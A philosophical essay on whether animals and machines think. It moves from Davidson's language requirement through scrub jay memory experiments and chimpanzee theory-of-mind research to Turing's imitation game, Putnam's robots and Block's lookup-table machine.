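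Peter Carruthers explains surprise without appealing to beliefs about beliefs. As *Animal Minds* describes his account, a mechanism responds to a conflict between two contents, such as that there is a coin in the pocket and that there is no coin in the pocket. It triggers a reaction that includes heightened alertness, widened eyes and attention to the empty pocket. On this account, being surprised means being aware of that reaction, which doesn't require any view about one's former belief. Searle and Michael Tye also hold that a creature can revise its beliefs in the light of evidence without being aware of doing so. If Malcolm's dog sniffed round the oak, found no scent and went to try the maple, it would have responded to its error without needing any beliefs about its own beliefs.

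Couto discusses young vervet monkeys, which often give the wrong alarm call and which older monkeys then seem to correct. In Davidson's view, correcting a creature's behaviour may change what it tends to do without teaching it that what it did was incorrect. He compared toilet-training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. Searle and Carruthers can accept this difference between changing a habit and recognising a mistake. They deny that a creature has to recognise its mistakes *as* mistakes before it can believe anything, and Davidson's comparison does not show that they are wrong.

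Davidson borrows a story from another philosopher, Donald Weiss, that is more awkward for his argument. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who lives alone on Earth and has no language. One day he finds some shiny metal, heats it and tries to hammer it into shape, but it will not bend. He tries again more slowly and fails again. He paces, then sits still for fifteen minutes, staring ahead. Suddenly he jumps up, piles far more wood on the fire, heats the metal again and succeeds in shaping it. Davidson complains that Weiss's description begs the question, but he agrees that what matters is whether Arthur is surprised, and accepts that if he is, he has beliefs and can reflect on them.

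But if something Arthur did could show that he was surprised, behaviour without language could be evidence of thought. Otherwise, Davidson's theory had already settled whether Arthur was surprised, regardless of what he did.

Human infants are the more familiar counterexample. A ten-month-old who cannot yet talk will pull away a cloth to get at a toy she has seen someone hide, and it is hard to describe this without saying that she thinks the toy is there. Davidson said that a week-old infant is no more a rational creature than a snail is, except that the infant will probably become one. Many people would accept that about the week-old but reject it for the ten-month-old. Davidson also has to explain how a child without thoughts learns her first words. In a passage that Couto quotes, he says that adults reward the sounds they find fitting and that the child comes to make similar sounds in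 situations she groups together, until her responses are complex enough to count as thoughts. On this account thought develops gradually, so some children must have only partly developed it. Davidson admitted that there are borderline cases, but still saw a large gap between having no thoughts and having any. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, checks his arguments against research on infants and animals and concludes that they fail to show that only humans have such states.

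### From the concept of belief to language

If a believer does need the concept of belief, it must understand that beliefs can be true or false, and so have some idea of a world that does not depend on what anyone believes. Davidson thought that creatures get this idea by communicating, and explained it by analogy with surveying. A person fixed to one spot can tell an object's direction but not its distance. Someone who can move can take a bearing from a second place and work out the distance, a method called triangulation. A solitary creature likewise has only its own responses to the world. Two creatures that respond to the same thing and can talk about it can find that they disagree, which gives meaning to the idea that one of them is mistaken.

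To complete the argument, Davidson would have had to show that a creature can grasp the contrast between belief and truth only through language. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he wrote, in a passage that Couto quotes, adding only that he had no idea what another way would be. Robert Lurz has suggested one. People often attribute beliefs to animals that lack language by watching what they do, so perhaps such an animal could do the same with another animal and compare beliefs without language. Davidson's doubts about the dog would show at most that these attributions are unjustified, which would not prevent an animal from making them. Researchers disagree about whether chimpanzees attribute beliefs to one another, but further work with them could help settle the question.

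Because of admissions like this one, Couto reads Davidson as a sceptic who held only that nobody can ever confirm that animals think. Some of Davidson's comments fit this reading, such as his remark that he was not arguing that a tribe of calling monkeys lacks beliefs. But he ends "Rational Animals" by restricting rationality to creatures that communicate in language, and he says outright in a note that only creatures that use language can think. It seems more likely that he believed this and knew he had not proved it.

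### Recombining concepts

If thought comes in degrees, a measure other than the presence or absence of language would be useful. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Elisabeth Camp proposes looking at how freely a thinker can recombine its concepts and whether it can use them when it is not confronted with the things they represent. Philosophers call this second ability stimulus-independence.

If a creature can think that it is chasing a cat, and can freely recombine the parts of that thought, it can also think that a cat is chasing it. *Animal Minds* reports that Camp doubts many animals have thoughts structured in this way, and the dog may be unable to think of being chased by a cat. But Camp asks that a thinker be able to entertain many of the possible combinations, not all of them, so animals can meet the standard to different degrees. Stimulus-independence also comes in degrees. The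 dog at the oak can no longer see the cat, but the chase has only just ended and the tree is in front of it. Goodall's chimpanzees, which carry their twigs in advance, seem to do rather better. Language would greatly extend both abilities, since people can put words together in new ways and use them at any time, but on this account thinking does not have to begin with language.

Researchers can look for both abilities in language models. Recombination is hard to test because a model's training data may include almost any ordinary construction, so researchers build artificial datasets and leave certain combinations out of the training set. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers put known words into familiar structures almost perfectly. At first, the models failed almost completely when the test required a new structure, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in the training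 data. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks in how the benchmark's answers were written, and the models improved significantly when researchers removed the quirks.

An experiment with a small transformer called Othello-GPT bears on stimulus-independence. Its developers trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, never on a picture or description of the board. Researchers could still read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity as though flipping a piece, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It was using a representation of something absent from its input. But Millière and Buckner note that there is no evidence that it played out possible games in advance. It apparently used the board only to choose its next move, which makes it more like the dog at the oak than like a chimpanzee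 preparing for a later meal.

### Language in a machine

For most of the time since Descartes, no machine could keep up a varied conversation, so people did not have to decide how language and thought were connected. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, observe that language models have disrupted the practical link between language and thought. These systems produce new and fitting replies on a wide range of subjects. They also seem to have the network of beliefs that Davidson thought the dog lacked, since a chatbot asked about trees will readily mention soil, water, leaves and fire. Anyone who has denied thought to animals because they lack language now has to say whether language is a sign of thought, a necessary condition for it or a sufficient one.

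Descartes, who took language as a sign of thought, could say that the sign has become less reliable. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text by people who were thinking when they wrote it, which might explain why the models' sentences make sense even if the models do not think. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in language that is not sufficient evidence of one, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that attributing a mental state to a machine need not always be a mistake. Someone who considers language a less reliable sign of thought needs other evidence about language models, and should also be readier to accept other evidence about animals.

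If language is only necessary, the argument about animals stands as it did, but it provides no reason to deny that language models think. Plants need water, and it does not follow that everything with water in it is a plant. A person who wants to exclude the models has to add another condition, and it ought to be one that they would have accepted before knowing which systems would fail it. (Some philosophers propose rationality.)

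Davidson went further and treated linguistic communication as sufficient for thought. "Rational Animals" says that such communication is enough to show that a creature grasps the difference between what it believes and what is the case. If language models communicate in his sense, then by his argument they think. He would probably have denied that they communicate in this sense. His 1990 essay on Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation argues that good answers are evidence that a machine has the syntax of a language, but do not show that it means anything by its words (summarised in Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality*, 2004). To mean something, the machine needs a history of engagement with other speakers and with objects in the world, and an interpreter must be able to observe which of those objects cause its responses.

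Davidson published this more than thirty years before ChatGPT, so he cannot have designed it to exclude such systems, and it fits what he required of animals. Whether the systems fail it is less clear. Millière and Buckner describe theories on which text alone can connect a model's words with things. On one, a name refers to a person through a chain of use that goes back to whoever first gave the name, and a model trained on human writing may inherit that connection, as most of us have inherited the name "Aristotle". On another, the connection depends on later training, which favours internal states that help to produce accurate answers and so may give those states the function of representing the world. Davidson wanted more than this: two parties responding to the same object and to each other. A chatbot that discusses a photograph with the person who took it comes closer to that than one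 that has only ever received text. A robot that talks with people about the objects it handles comes closer still, and Davidson could hardly exclude it for never having dealt with speakers or objects.

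## Scrub jays: how evidence for animal thought is built up

Malcolm and Davidson could argue about the dog without experiments. For much of the twentieth century, few scientists would have run any, because behaviourism had taught them not to study animals' minds. The American zoologist Donald Griffin argued against this in *The Question of Animal Awareness* (1976, revised in 1981), which asked whether animals think about what they do.

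Griffin, who became known for helping to discover that bats navigate by echo, thought that too much caution had slowed him down. Authorities had warned that a flying insect was too small to return an audible echo, so for several years he did not seriously consider that bats might hunt by echo. His experiments showed that they do hunt this way. In a dark room, with noise loud enough to drown out the wingbeats of fruit flies, his bats gained weight about as fast as they did in the quiet with the lights on. He blamed such delays on a "simplicity filter" and believed that something similar kept his colleagues from asking about thought in animals.

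According to Griffin, the behaviourists were at first agnostic about whether animals have mental states. They set the question aside because they had no good way to study it, but over the decades this became an assumption that animals have none. To show how strong the taboo had become, he ranked twenty terms from respectable to forbidden. "Pattern recognition" came first and "consciousness" last, with "thought" fourth from the bottom.

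In *Cognitive Ethology*, Bekoff and Allen (1997) collected the attacks that followed. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes accused Griffin of muddled thinking. The evolutionary biologist George Williams wanted to delete the mental from biology because it is private and biology must deal with what scientists can demonstrate publicly. Griffin had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that scientists inferred genes and atoms from their effects before anyone could observe them. His answer works better for thinking than for consciousness. A memory or an inference should change what an animal does, and an experimenter can look for that change, but it is much less clear what consciousness would change. Griffin did not separate the two, and Ristau recalls in *Donald R. Griffin's Question of Animal Awareness* that Griffin's proposal that many animals may be conscious was especially controversial.

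David McFarland's complaint was harder to dismiss. He said a scientist may start from a hunch, but the hunch has to lead to a theory that evidence could reject, and he thought nobody working on animal cognition had produced one. Even Bekoff and Allen, who sympathised with Griffin, thought he often treated anecdotes and anthropomorphism superficially.

### Worms and peanuts

Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson's work on western scrub jays is a good answer to McFarland. These birds, members of the crow family, hide food and dig it up later. In Sridhar's *Revisiting Clayton and Dickinson 1998* (2017), Clayton says that when she first suggested to Dickinson that jays might have this kind of memory, he could not think of a reason why they would need it. She pointed out that some of their food spoils, so it would help them to remember how long ago they had hidden it.

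Their experiment, published in 1998, used peanuts, which stay fresh, and wax worms (moth larvae), which jays prefer but which rot. Each jay got a sand-filled ice-cube tray with one half covered, and had 15 minutes to hide one of the foods in the open half. It hid the other food in the other half 120 hours later. Four hours after that, it could search both halves. By then, the worms had been buried for 4 hours on trials where the jay hid them second, and for 124 hours on trials where it hid them first.

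Clayton and Dickinson divided 23 hand-raised jays into three groups, which differed in what happened to old worms during training. In the "Degrade" group, the worms had rotted by the time the birds returned to them. In the "Replenish" group, the experimenters had swapped the old worms for fresh ones, and in the "Pilfer" group, they had taken the worms away, as a thief would. For the tests, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand. If the Degrade birds remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, they should look for worms after four hours and for peanuts after 124 hours.

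| Group | What training taught about old worms | First search on the worm side after 4 hours | First search on the worm side after 124 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degrade | They rot | 80% | 0% |
| Replenish | They stay fresh | 100% | 100% |
| Pilfer | They disappear | 100% | 71% |

The total number of searches showed much the same pattern, except that the Pilfer birds had no clear preference after the long delay. The groups were small. Six birds dropped out of the analysis because they did not hide both foods during the tests. That left five in the Degrade group, so the 80% is four birds out of five.

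With the food removed and the sand changed, the jays could not find anything by smell or sight. Each trial also used a new tray with its own arrangement of Lego bricks around it, so the jays could not simply return to a spot where they had found food before. The Replenish group was the most important control. If jays forget worms faster than peanuts, or have an instinct to avoid old worms, the Replenish birds should have switched to peanuts too. They didn't, so the Degrade group's switch must have depended on learning that worms rot.

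### Explanations that survived the first experiment

The tests did not rule out one rival explanation. On both tests, the correct half for a Degrade bird was the half it had filled most recently, so a jay could have done well by searching wherever its memory felt fresher, without any idea of how old the worms were. There was already reason to doubt this explanation, because the Replenish birds did not search that way, and because recency would have been a poor guide in early training, when the jays hid one food straight after the other. Clayton and Dickinson tested the explanation separately in a later experiment. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, reports that the jays were not relying on how familiar the two sides were.

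Other critics suggested that the jays remember worms vividly at first and that the memory then fades. But *Why might animals remember?* reports that jays can also learn to look for worms after a long interval and not after a short one, which is the opposite of what a fading memory would produce. The same review describes an experiment in which jays discovered that a kind of food decayed at an unexpected rate. They then changed their minds about whether other food of that kind had gone off, even if they had hidden it before making the discovery. This is harder to explain as habit, because the birds had not yet been rewarded or disappointed at those hiding places. They had to combine an old memory with a new fact. This could be described as one association (this place with worms) linked to another (worms with rot), but that description would already include most of what Clayton and Dickinson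 wanted to say about the jays.

Jays search almost compulsively, so when a tray has two halves, a bird that avoids one half will search the other whether or not it expects to find anything there. To address this problem, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, used four trays, two of which the birds could not reach until it was time to search. Eleven jays started, but only four completed both tests. After four hours, all four went first to the worm tray. After 76 hours, one went to the nuts, one to the worms, and two tried trays in which they had hidden nothing.

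The total counts leaned in the expected direction, but if delay made no difference to which food the jays looked for, chance would produce a result like this about a quarter of the time. Worsfold and colleagues say that their data add confidence in the earlier findings, but the study seems too small to add much, and the first searches after the long delay look rather like what a fading memory would produce. The case for the jays still depends mainly on the earlier experiments.

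### Why "episodic-like"

Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which is knowing facts, from episodic memory, which is remembering events one has lived through. Endel Tulving drew this distinction in 1972 and described episodic memory as storing information about dated events and their relations in time and space. That translates fairly directly into what, where and when, all of which experimenters can test in a bird. But Tulving later added that remembering an event involves consciously re-experiencing it. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, point out that there is no accepted sign of consciousness that does not rely on language. Clayton and Dickinson therefore used the term "episodic-like", to claim only the memory for what, where and when that they had tested and leave open whether the birds consciously re-experience events.

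Clayton had discussed with Tulving what evidence would convince him. Tulving thought the label was fair, but told her that a positive result would make him tighten his definition of episodic memory in humans. Theories of human memory already mentioned conscious re-experiencing before the jay results came out, so nobody invented that criterion to exclude jays, although Tulving's reply does sound like changing the standard to avoid the conclusion. But anyone who treats conscious re-experiencing as decisive has given up on settling the question by observing animals' behaviour.

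Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, gives a better reason to revise the criteria. He knows what happened in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776, but he does not remember it happening. He might also vividly remember meeting someone without knowing where or when. So knowing what happened, where and when is not enough for episodic memory, nor is it always necessary. This objection is persuasive because it rests on human cases and does not depend on research on jays.

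Zentall proposes asking animals an unexpected question about something they had no reason to memorise. In one of his experiments, pigeons first learned to peck a red light if they had just been fed and a green one if they had not. In a separate task, they learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. Then, without warning, the red and green lights appeared after the lines. The pigeons chose correctly on over 66% of these trials, where guessing would give 50%. When the experimenters reversed the outcomes, so that food followed the horizontal lines, accuracy rose to over 80%, so the birds were going by whether they had just been fed, not by what the lines usually meant. They only had to remember this for a moment, though, while the scrub jays had to remember worms buried five days earlier. A more recent experiment by Clayton's team found that Eurasian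 jays can also recall incidental details of past events (*Some birds demonstrate episodic memory similar to humans*, Advanced Science News, 2024).

Davies and Clayton note that humans fail some of these tests, and that a person's score on one kind does not necessarily predict their score on another. The tests probably measure several abilities, and "episodic-like memory" may not be a single ability.

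### Planning, thieves and Povinelli's argument

Hiding food might require thought about the future, though remembering where it is does not. According to *Role of prospective cognition in food caching and recovery*, jays hide less of a food if it has always rotted or disappeared by the time they return. The gap between hiding and returning was too long for the disappointment to directly punish hiding. But a jay that planned for rot and theft should care how long its food will stay buried, and *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* reports no sign of such a preference.

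Jays also protect food that another bird has watched them hide. Clayton told Sridhar that only jays that have stolen food move their own after being watched. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has given the best-known reasons for not concluding from such behavior that a former thief knows what the watcher is thinking.

Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"* (2024) quotes a 2000 essay by Povinelli, Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone. They suggest that primates were deceiving one another, bearing grudges and reconciling long before any of them could represent what another animal believed. In their view, humans later evolved that ability and used it to reinterpret things they already did. Even in humans, a thought about somebody's beliefs may accompany an action without causing it. If so, an ape could deceive others as humans do without thinking about minds in the way humans can.

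This leads to a general problem for experiments. A chimpanzee cannot observe that a rival *sees* a banana, only visible signs of it, such as the rival's face pointing towards the banana with nothing in the way. It might infer from these signs that the rival sees the banana and will therefore take it. But it could also predict directly from the direction of the face that the rival will take the banana, and it would behave in the same way. A sceptic can give this kind of explanation for any experiment. The jays, for example, might be following a rule to move food that was hidden with another bird present. The sceptic's explanation also seems to assume less, since everyone agrees that an animal that understands minds must first notice faces and postures.

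One reply is that sceptics devise such rules after seeing the results, as critics often do with associative explanations, and need a new rule for each experiment. The other is that Povinelli's argument concerns only thoughts about mental states. He argued that animals' beliefs and desires could produce remarkably complex social behaviour without any thoughts *about* beliefs and desires. This does not apply to a jay that works out that its worms have rotted, because the jay is reasoning about worms.

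### Changing the test and the question in chimpanzee research

Research on what chimpanzees understand about other minds began in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to others. They speculated that chimpanzees might have a theory of mind "not markedly different from our own", but allowed that chimpanzees might attribute different kinds of states.

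Some early results were discouraging. In the 1990s Povinelli found that young chimpanzees begged for food about as readily from a person with a bucket over their head as from someone who could see them. Other researchers thought the situation was too unnatural, since wild chimpanzees compete for food more than they beg for it. In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for two pieces of food, one of which was hidden from the dominant chimpanzee by a barrier. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the hidden piece more often. Researchers also gradually went from asking whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind to asking which mental states they understand. For example, they might understand seeing but not false belief.

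These changes can look like progress or like excuses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when a result goes against a hypothesis, it is often unclear whether to give up the hypothesis or blame an assumption about the experiment. Hare's team blamed the experiment, but then ran a new one that the chimpanzees could have failed. By contrast, von Osten's supporters said that Hans gave wrong answers for fun. It would still be worrying if researchers found a reason to discount every failure. Researchers have regularly blamed failed attempts to repeat experiments on chimpanzees' theory of mind on changes in the setting. Some failures are also never published. In a survey of 210 researchers in comparative cognition, the median respondent expected 80% of their studies to be published, and 29 mentioned negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing.

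### Looking at the mistakes

Alex Taylor and colleagues argued in 2022 that the field pays too much attention to whether animals succeed, because many different processes can lead to success. They recommend signature testing, in which an explanation must also account for an animal's errors, limits and biases. A model of human judgment by Peter Battaglia and colleagues illustrates this approach. It runs a rough simulation of physical objects to predict, for example, whether a tower of blocks will fall, and it reproduces people's illusions and biases as well as their correct answers.

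Four trays are better than two mainly because they show where the jays search when they stop looking for worms. A jay that has lost track of its food should try any tray, while one that expects the worms to be rotten should go to the nuts. Worsfold and colleagues also separated precise pokes of the beak from broad sweeps across the surface, reasoning that a jay pokes when it is aiming at a particular hiding place. Pokes shifted significantly towards the worm tray after the short delay (p = 0.008), but sweeps did not. With four birds and many comparisons, this is only a preliminary result that needs following up.

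Signature testing does not completely answer Povinelli, because a sceptic can add rules to cover the errors too. But a rule made up to explain why jays find fresh worms gives no reason to expect any particular kind of mistake. If the rival theory predicted the mistakes before anyone looked, that is a reason to prefer it.

### Five criteria and when researchers settled on them

The work on jays and chimpanzees suggests five things to look for when asking whether an animal thinks. Researchers had chosen only some of them before they saw the results.

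| Criterion | Example in jays | Before or after the first results? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using information about absent things | Searching for food the experimenters had removed | Before: it came from Tulving's 1972 definition |
| Resisting simpler explanations | Smell, place habits and faster forgetting of worms | Partly before: these controls were in the 1998 design, but the test of familiarity came later |
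| Flexibility | Using news about decay that arrived after hiding the food | After: Clayton and colleagues had made it an explicit requirement by 2003 |
| Success on new problems | New trays, and later questions about incidental details | Partly before: the trays were new from the start, but the unexpected questions came later |
| A characteristic pattern of errors | Where jays search after a long delay | After: Taylor and colleagues proposed signature testing in 2022 |

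The claim about Hans was so definite that Pfungst could say in advance what would prove von Osten right. Researchers studying memory or theory of mind have had to work out what they were looking for as they went along, and it would be unreasonable to fault them for every criterion they added later. But each criterion should be one that an animal could fail. Chimpanzees failed the what-where-when test, according to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards*, and found food by associating it with locations instead. Zentall describes pigeons that learned the what, the where and the when of a stimulus separately but did not seem to join them into a single memory. Nobody can test whether a jay relives burying a worm, because nobody knows what a jay would do differently if it did.

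## Turing's imitation game: is machine thinking discovered or decided?

Clayton and Dickinson dealt with a hard question about memory by testing the part they could test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) went further and replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a party game.

Turing first considered defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use. But that, he wrote, would make it hard to avoid answering the question "Can machines think?" with a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He did not say why, but a later passage suggests one reason. He wrote that people have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and each useless outside a narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. A poll in 1950 would largely have reflected people's experience with such machines.

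In *Empirical Investigations*, Livengood and Sytsma argue that experiments can show what people ordinarily mean by "think", but that simply asking people whether machines can think may not reveal much. When they asked small online samples of English speakers, about 26% of one group said that a machine could think, 36% of another said that a computer could, and 48% of a third said that a robot could. Nearly everyone also agreed that computers and robots are machines. The difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant (p = 0.02), so the choice of noun probably affected some answers. Even a perfect survey would show only what people mean by "think", not what a machine does.

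### How the game works

The game starts with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and exchanges typed messages with them to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Later in the paper the machine plays against a man, and most people now describe the game as a judge trying to tell a machine from a human.

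Typing hides the players' looks and voices, which Turing considered irrelevant. The interrogator can ask about almost anything, including poetry, chess and arithmetic. In one of Turing's examples, a player takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would be programmed to make mistakes, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

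Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He thought this would take storage for about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times what the Manchester computer of his day could hold. He also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Either prediction could come true without the other, since machines might win the game while people still refused to say that they think, or people might come to say it of machines that could not hold a conversation.

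### A definition, a sign or a replacement

In an introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland argues that Turing was not defining thinking as success in the game, although many readers have thought he was. Turing allowed that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and still lose because it was so unlike a human being. That would be impossible if thinking meant winning. In a BBC discussion in 1952, Turing said that he did not want to give a definition of thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing" inside his head.

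Success in the game might still be sufficient for thinking without being necessary. Copeland compares it to breathing spontaneously, which shows that someone is alive, but people can be alive without it. Freire and colleagues say Turing did not claim that success was *logically* sufficient, which would make an unthinking winner impossible in principle. He may only have thought that no such machine would turn up in practice.

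The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* supports a weaker reading, in which success makes it more probable that a machine thinks. How much more depends on the length of the conversations, the skill of the judges and the number of times the machine succeeds. Success in one five-minute conversation with an inexpert judge would be weak evidence, and a long series of wins against experts would be much stronger.

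Turing described the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he called too meaningless to deserve discussion. But he admitted that he could not abandon the original question entirely, because people would disagree about whether the replacement was appropriate. Livengood and Sytsma press this point, asking how anyone can tell that the new question is close enough to the old one without first clarifying what "think" means. I think anyone who cares about the game because of its connection with thinking is in practice using it as evidence.

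The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing replied that if only the thinker can know that thinking is going on, then nobody knows that other people think either. He said we normally avoid arguing about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but a weaker one to someone who infers that other people think partly from their similar brains and upbringing. Machines don't share those similarities, so a judgement about whether they think has to depend more on the conversation.

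### The view that the question is about a word

Turing attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics in 1939, and Livengood and Sytsma suspect that Turing had him in mind when he mocked the idea of a poll. Wittgenstein held that a word's meaning is, in most cases, its use in the language. In notes dictated in the 1930s, he contrasted asking whether a machine can think with asking whether a machine can liquefy a gas. People might once have asked about the gas because they did not yet know of a machine that could liquefy one. Talk of a machine thinking seemed to him somehow nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour.

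In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein denied that "a machine cannot think" is an empirical statement. He wrote that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or is like one. He also said that we can attribute sensations, sight and consciousness only to living human beings and to what resembles them or behaves like them.

This does not rule out thinking machines. Wittgenstein added that people also say dolls and spirits think. He was describing how people used the word, and they may come to use it differently. People also have to investigate whether a machine fits his phrase "what is like one," since it may be like a human being in some ways and not in others.

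In the late 1950s the American philosopher Paul Ziff argued for a stricter limit, though he was writing about feelings. He said that robots are mechanisms, which can break down but cannot die, and that only living creatures can literally have feelings. Okamoto (2018) observes in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate* that this argument does not depend on the state of technology. Better robots therefore could not answer Ziff unless they led people to call a robot alive. Extending his argument to thinking would also require showing that only living creatures can think, and it is hard to see what would support that except a habit of speech or a theory about what life contributes to thought.

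Ziff had another argument that relied more on facts. A robot's makers can program it to act tired whenever they like, so its behavior shows what they chose, not how the robot feels. This argument has some force against chatbots, because developers can train them to affirm or deny having feelings. It has less force when a system solves an unfamiliar problem, because developers can't make a system good at mathematics just by training it to say that it is.

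The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the question in 1984, writing that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. Noam Chomsky has made a similar comparison with flying. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly, and they could say the same of an Olympic long jumper, who covers about a tenth of the distance of a champion chicken. Chomsky regards such questions as decisions about whether to extend a metaphor. In Russian, the verb *plavat'* covers both swimming and sailing, so a Russian speaker can use one word for what a fish and a submarine do without having discovered anything about submarines.

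Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, reached a similar conclusion with a longer argument. He imagined a community of robots that speak English and do not know what they are made of. When something looks red to one of them, a switch inside it called flip-flop 72 is on. After centuries of research the robots discover this, and their philosophers start to argue about whether seeing red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on, just as human philosophers argue about sensations and brain states. One side points out that a robot can know that something looks red without knowing anything about its switches.

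Putnam supposed that such a robot's inner states could relate to one another, to what it senses and to what it does exactly as a psychological theory describes for humans. He concluded that the question of whether the robot is conscious calls for a decision, not a discovery. He recommended deciding that it is, because he thought discriminating against a robot for its hard body was as silly as discriminating against a person for their skin colour.

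Putnam's conclusion was about consciousness, which he defined broadly as having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits. Someone who thinks feelings are a special problem could agree with him about feelings and still believe that evidence can show whether a robot reasons. More importantly, he asked for a decision only after assuming that the robot's psychology matched a human being's, which nobody has shown for a language model.

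### What is left to find out about a submarine

Dijkstra and Chomsky are right about the submarine. If an engineer knows everything about how it moves, including its speed, propeller and the flow of water round its hull, the engineer would learn nothing more about it by finding out whether it swims.

But suppose someone on the shore sees a dark shape crossing a lake and wonders whether it is swimming. It may be drifting, being towed by a boat, or moving under its own power, and they can find out which by watching more closely. Whether it is swimming becomes only a question of which verb to use once they know that the shape is a submarine and how submarines work. Similarly, when von Osten's neighbours asked whether Hans could calculate, they wanted to know where the right answers came from, and Pfungst found out.

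People who ask whether a language model thinks are mostly like the person on the shore. They may want to know whether it works out its answer or recalls one from its training data, and whether it would cope if someone changed the problem. Researchers can investigate both. If they knew everything about what the model does and how it does it, people might still disagree about whether to call it thinking, and the submarine comparison would then be fair. It is a bad reason not to investigate. (Someone who believes that thinking requires consciousness may say that another fact would remain unknown, but submarines do not help with that.)

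### Pluto and the whale

Even when only a decision remains, some decisions are better than others. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet". Astronomers had found Eris, a body about the size of Pluto, and expected to find more like it. An early draft of the definition would have recognised twelve planets, including Pluto and Eris. The definition that won requires a planet to have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded both and left eight planets. The vote changed nothing about Pluto and could have gone the other way, but it would have been arbitrary to keep Pluto and reject Eris when they were so alike.

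The purpose of a classification matters too. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the law required dealers to pay to have fish oil inspected. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is, but the jury sided with the inspector and decided that whale oil was fish oil. That may have been a sensible way to regulate oil, but biologists had good reason to group whales with mammals. Someone who learns that a whale is a mammal can infer that it breathes air and suckles its young, which they could not have guessed from its shape.

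A decision about "think" can meet similar standards. If a jay reasons because it combines an old memory with new information, then a machine that does the same also reasons, unless someone can name a difference that matters. The word should also help us explain and predict behavior. It is useful to distinguish working out an answer from recalling one, for example, if only systems that work out their answers can handle new versions of a problem. These standards don't guarantee a single correct classification. Biologists still find it convenient to call a lungfish a fish, for instance, even though it is more closely related to a cow than to a trout.

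### A machine that looks up its answers

How a system produces its answers can matter even if the answers are perfect. The best-known argument for this is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), although Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956. Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant something like having thought or reason.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined a team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches its stored list for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all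 three sentences, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed. Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

Block considered the objection that he was just redefining "intelligent". He answered with a story about a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The man will either draw both games or win one and lose the other, an excellent result for someone who may know almost nothing about chess. Anyone who learns how he did it will stop treating his results as a sign of genius, without changing what they mean by "genius". Block also drew on the idea that something can have all the usual marks of a kind and still not belong to it, as whales turned out not to be fish.

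He did not require a thinking machine to work as humans do. If Martians behaved as intelligently as people but had different psychological mechanisms, he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claimed only that some mechanisms rule out intelligence. He admitted that he could not say much about what his machine lacked, but he suggested that it might have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving.

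The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, against Block, that the machine does process information, if inefficiently, and so might count as having some intelligence. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that it has none but thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings. I find Block more convincing, because anyone who learned how the machine worked would stop giving it credit for its jokes, however good they were.

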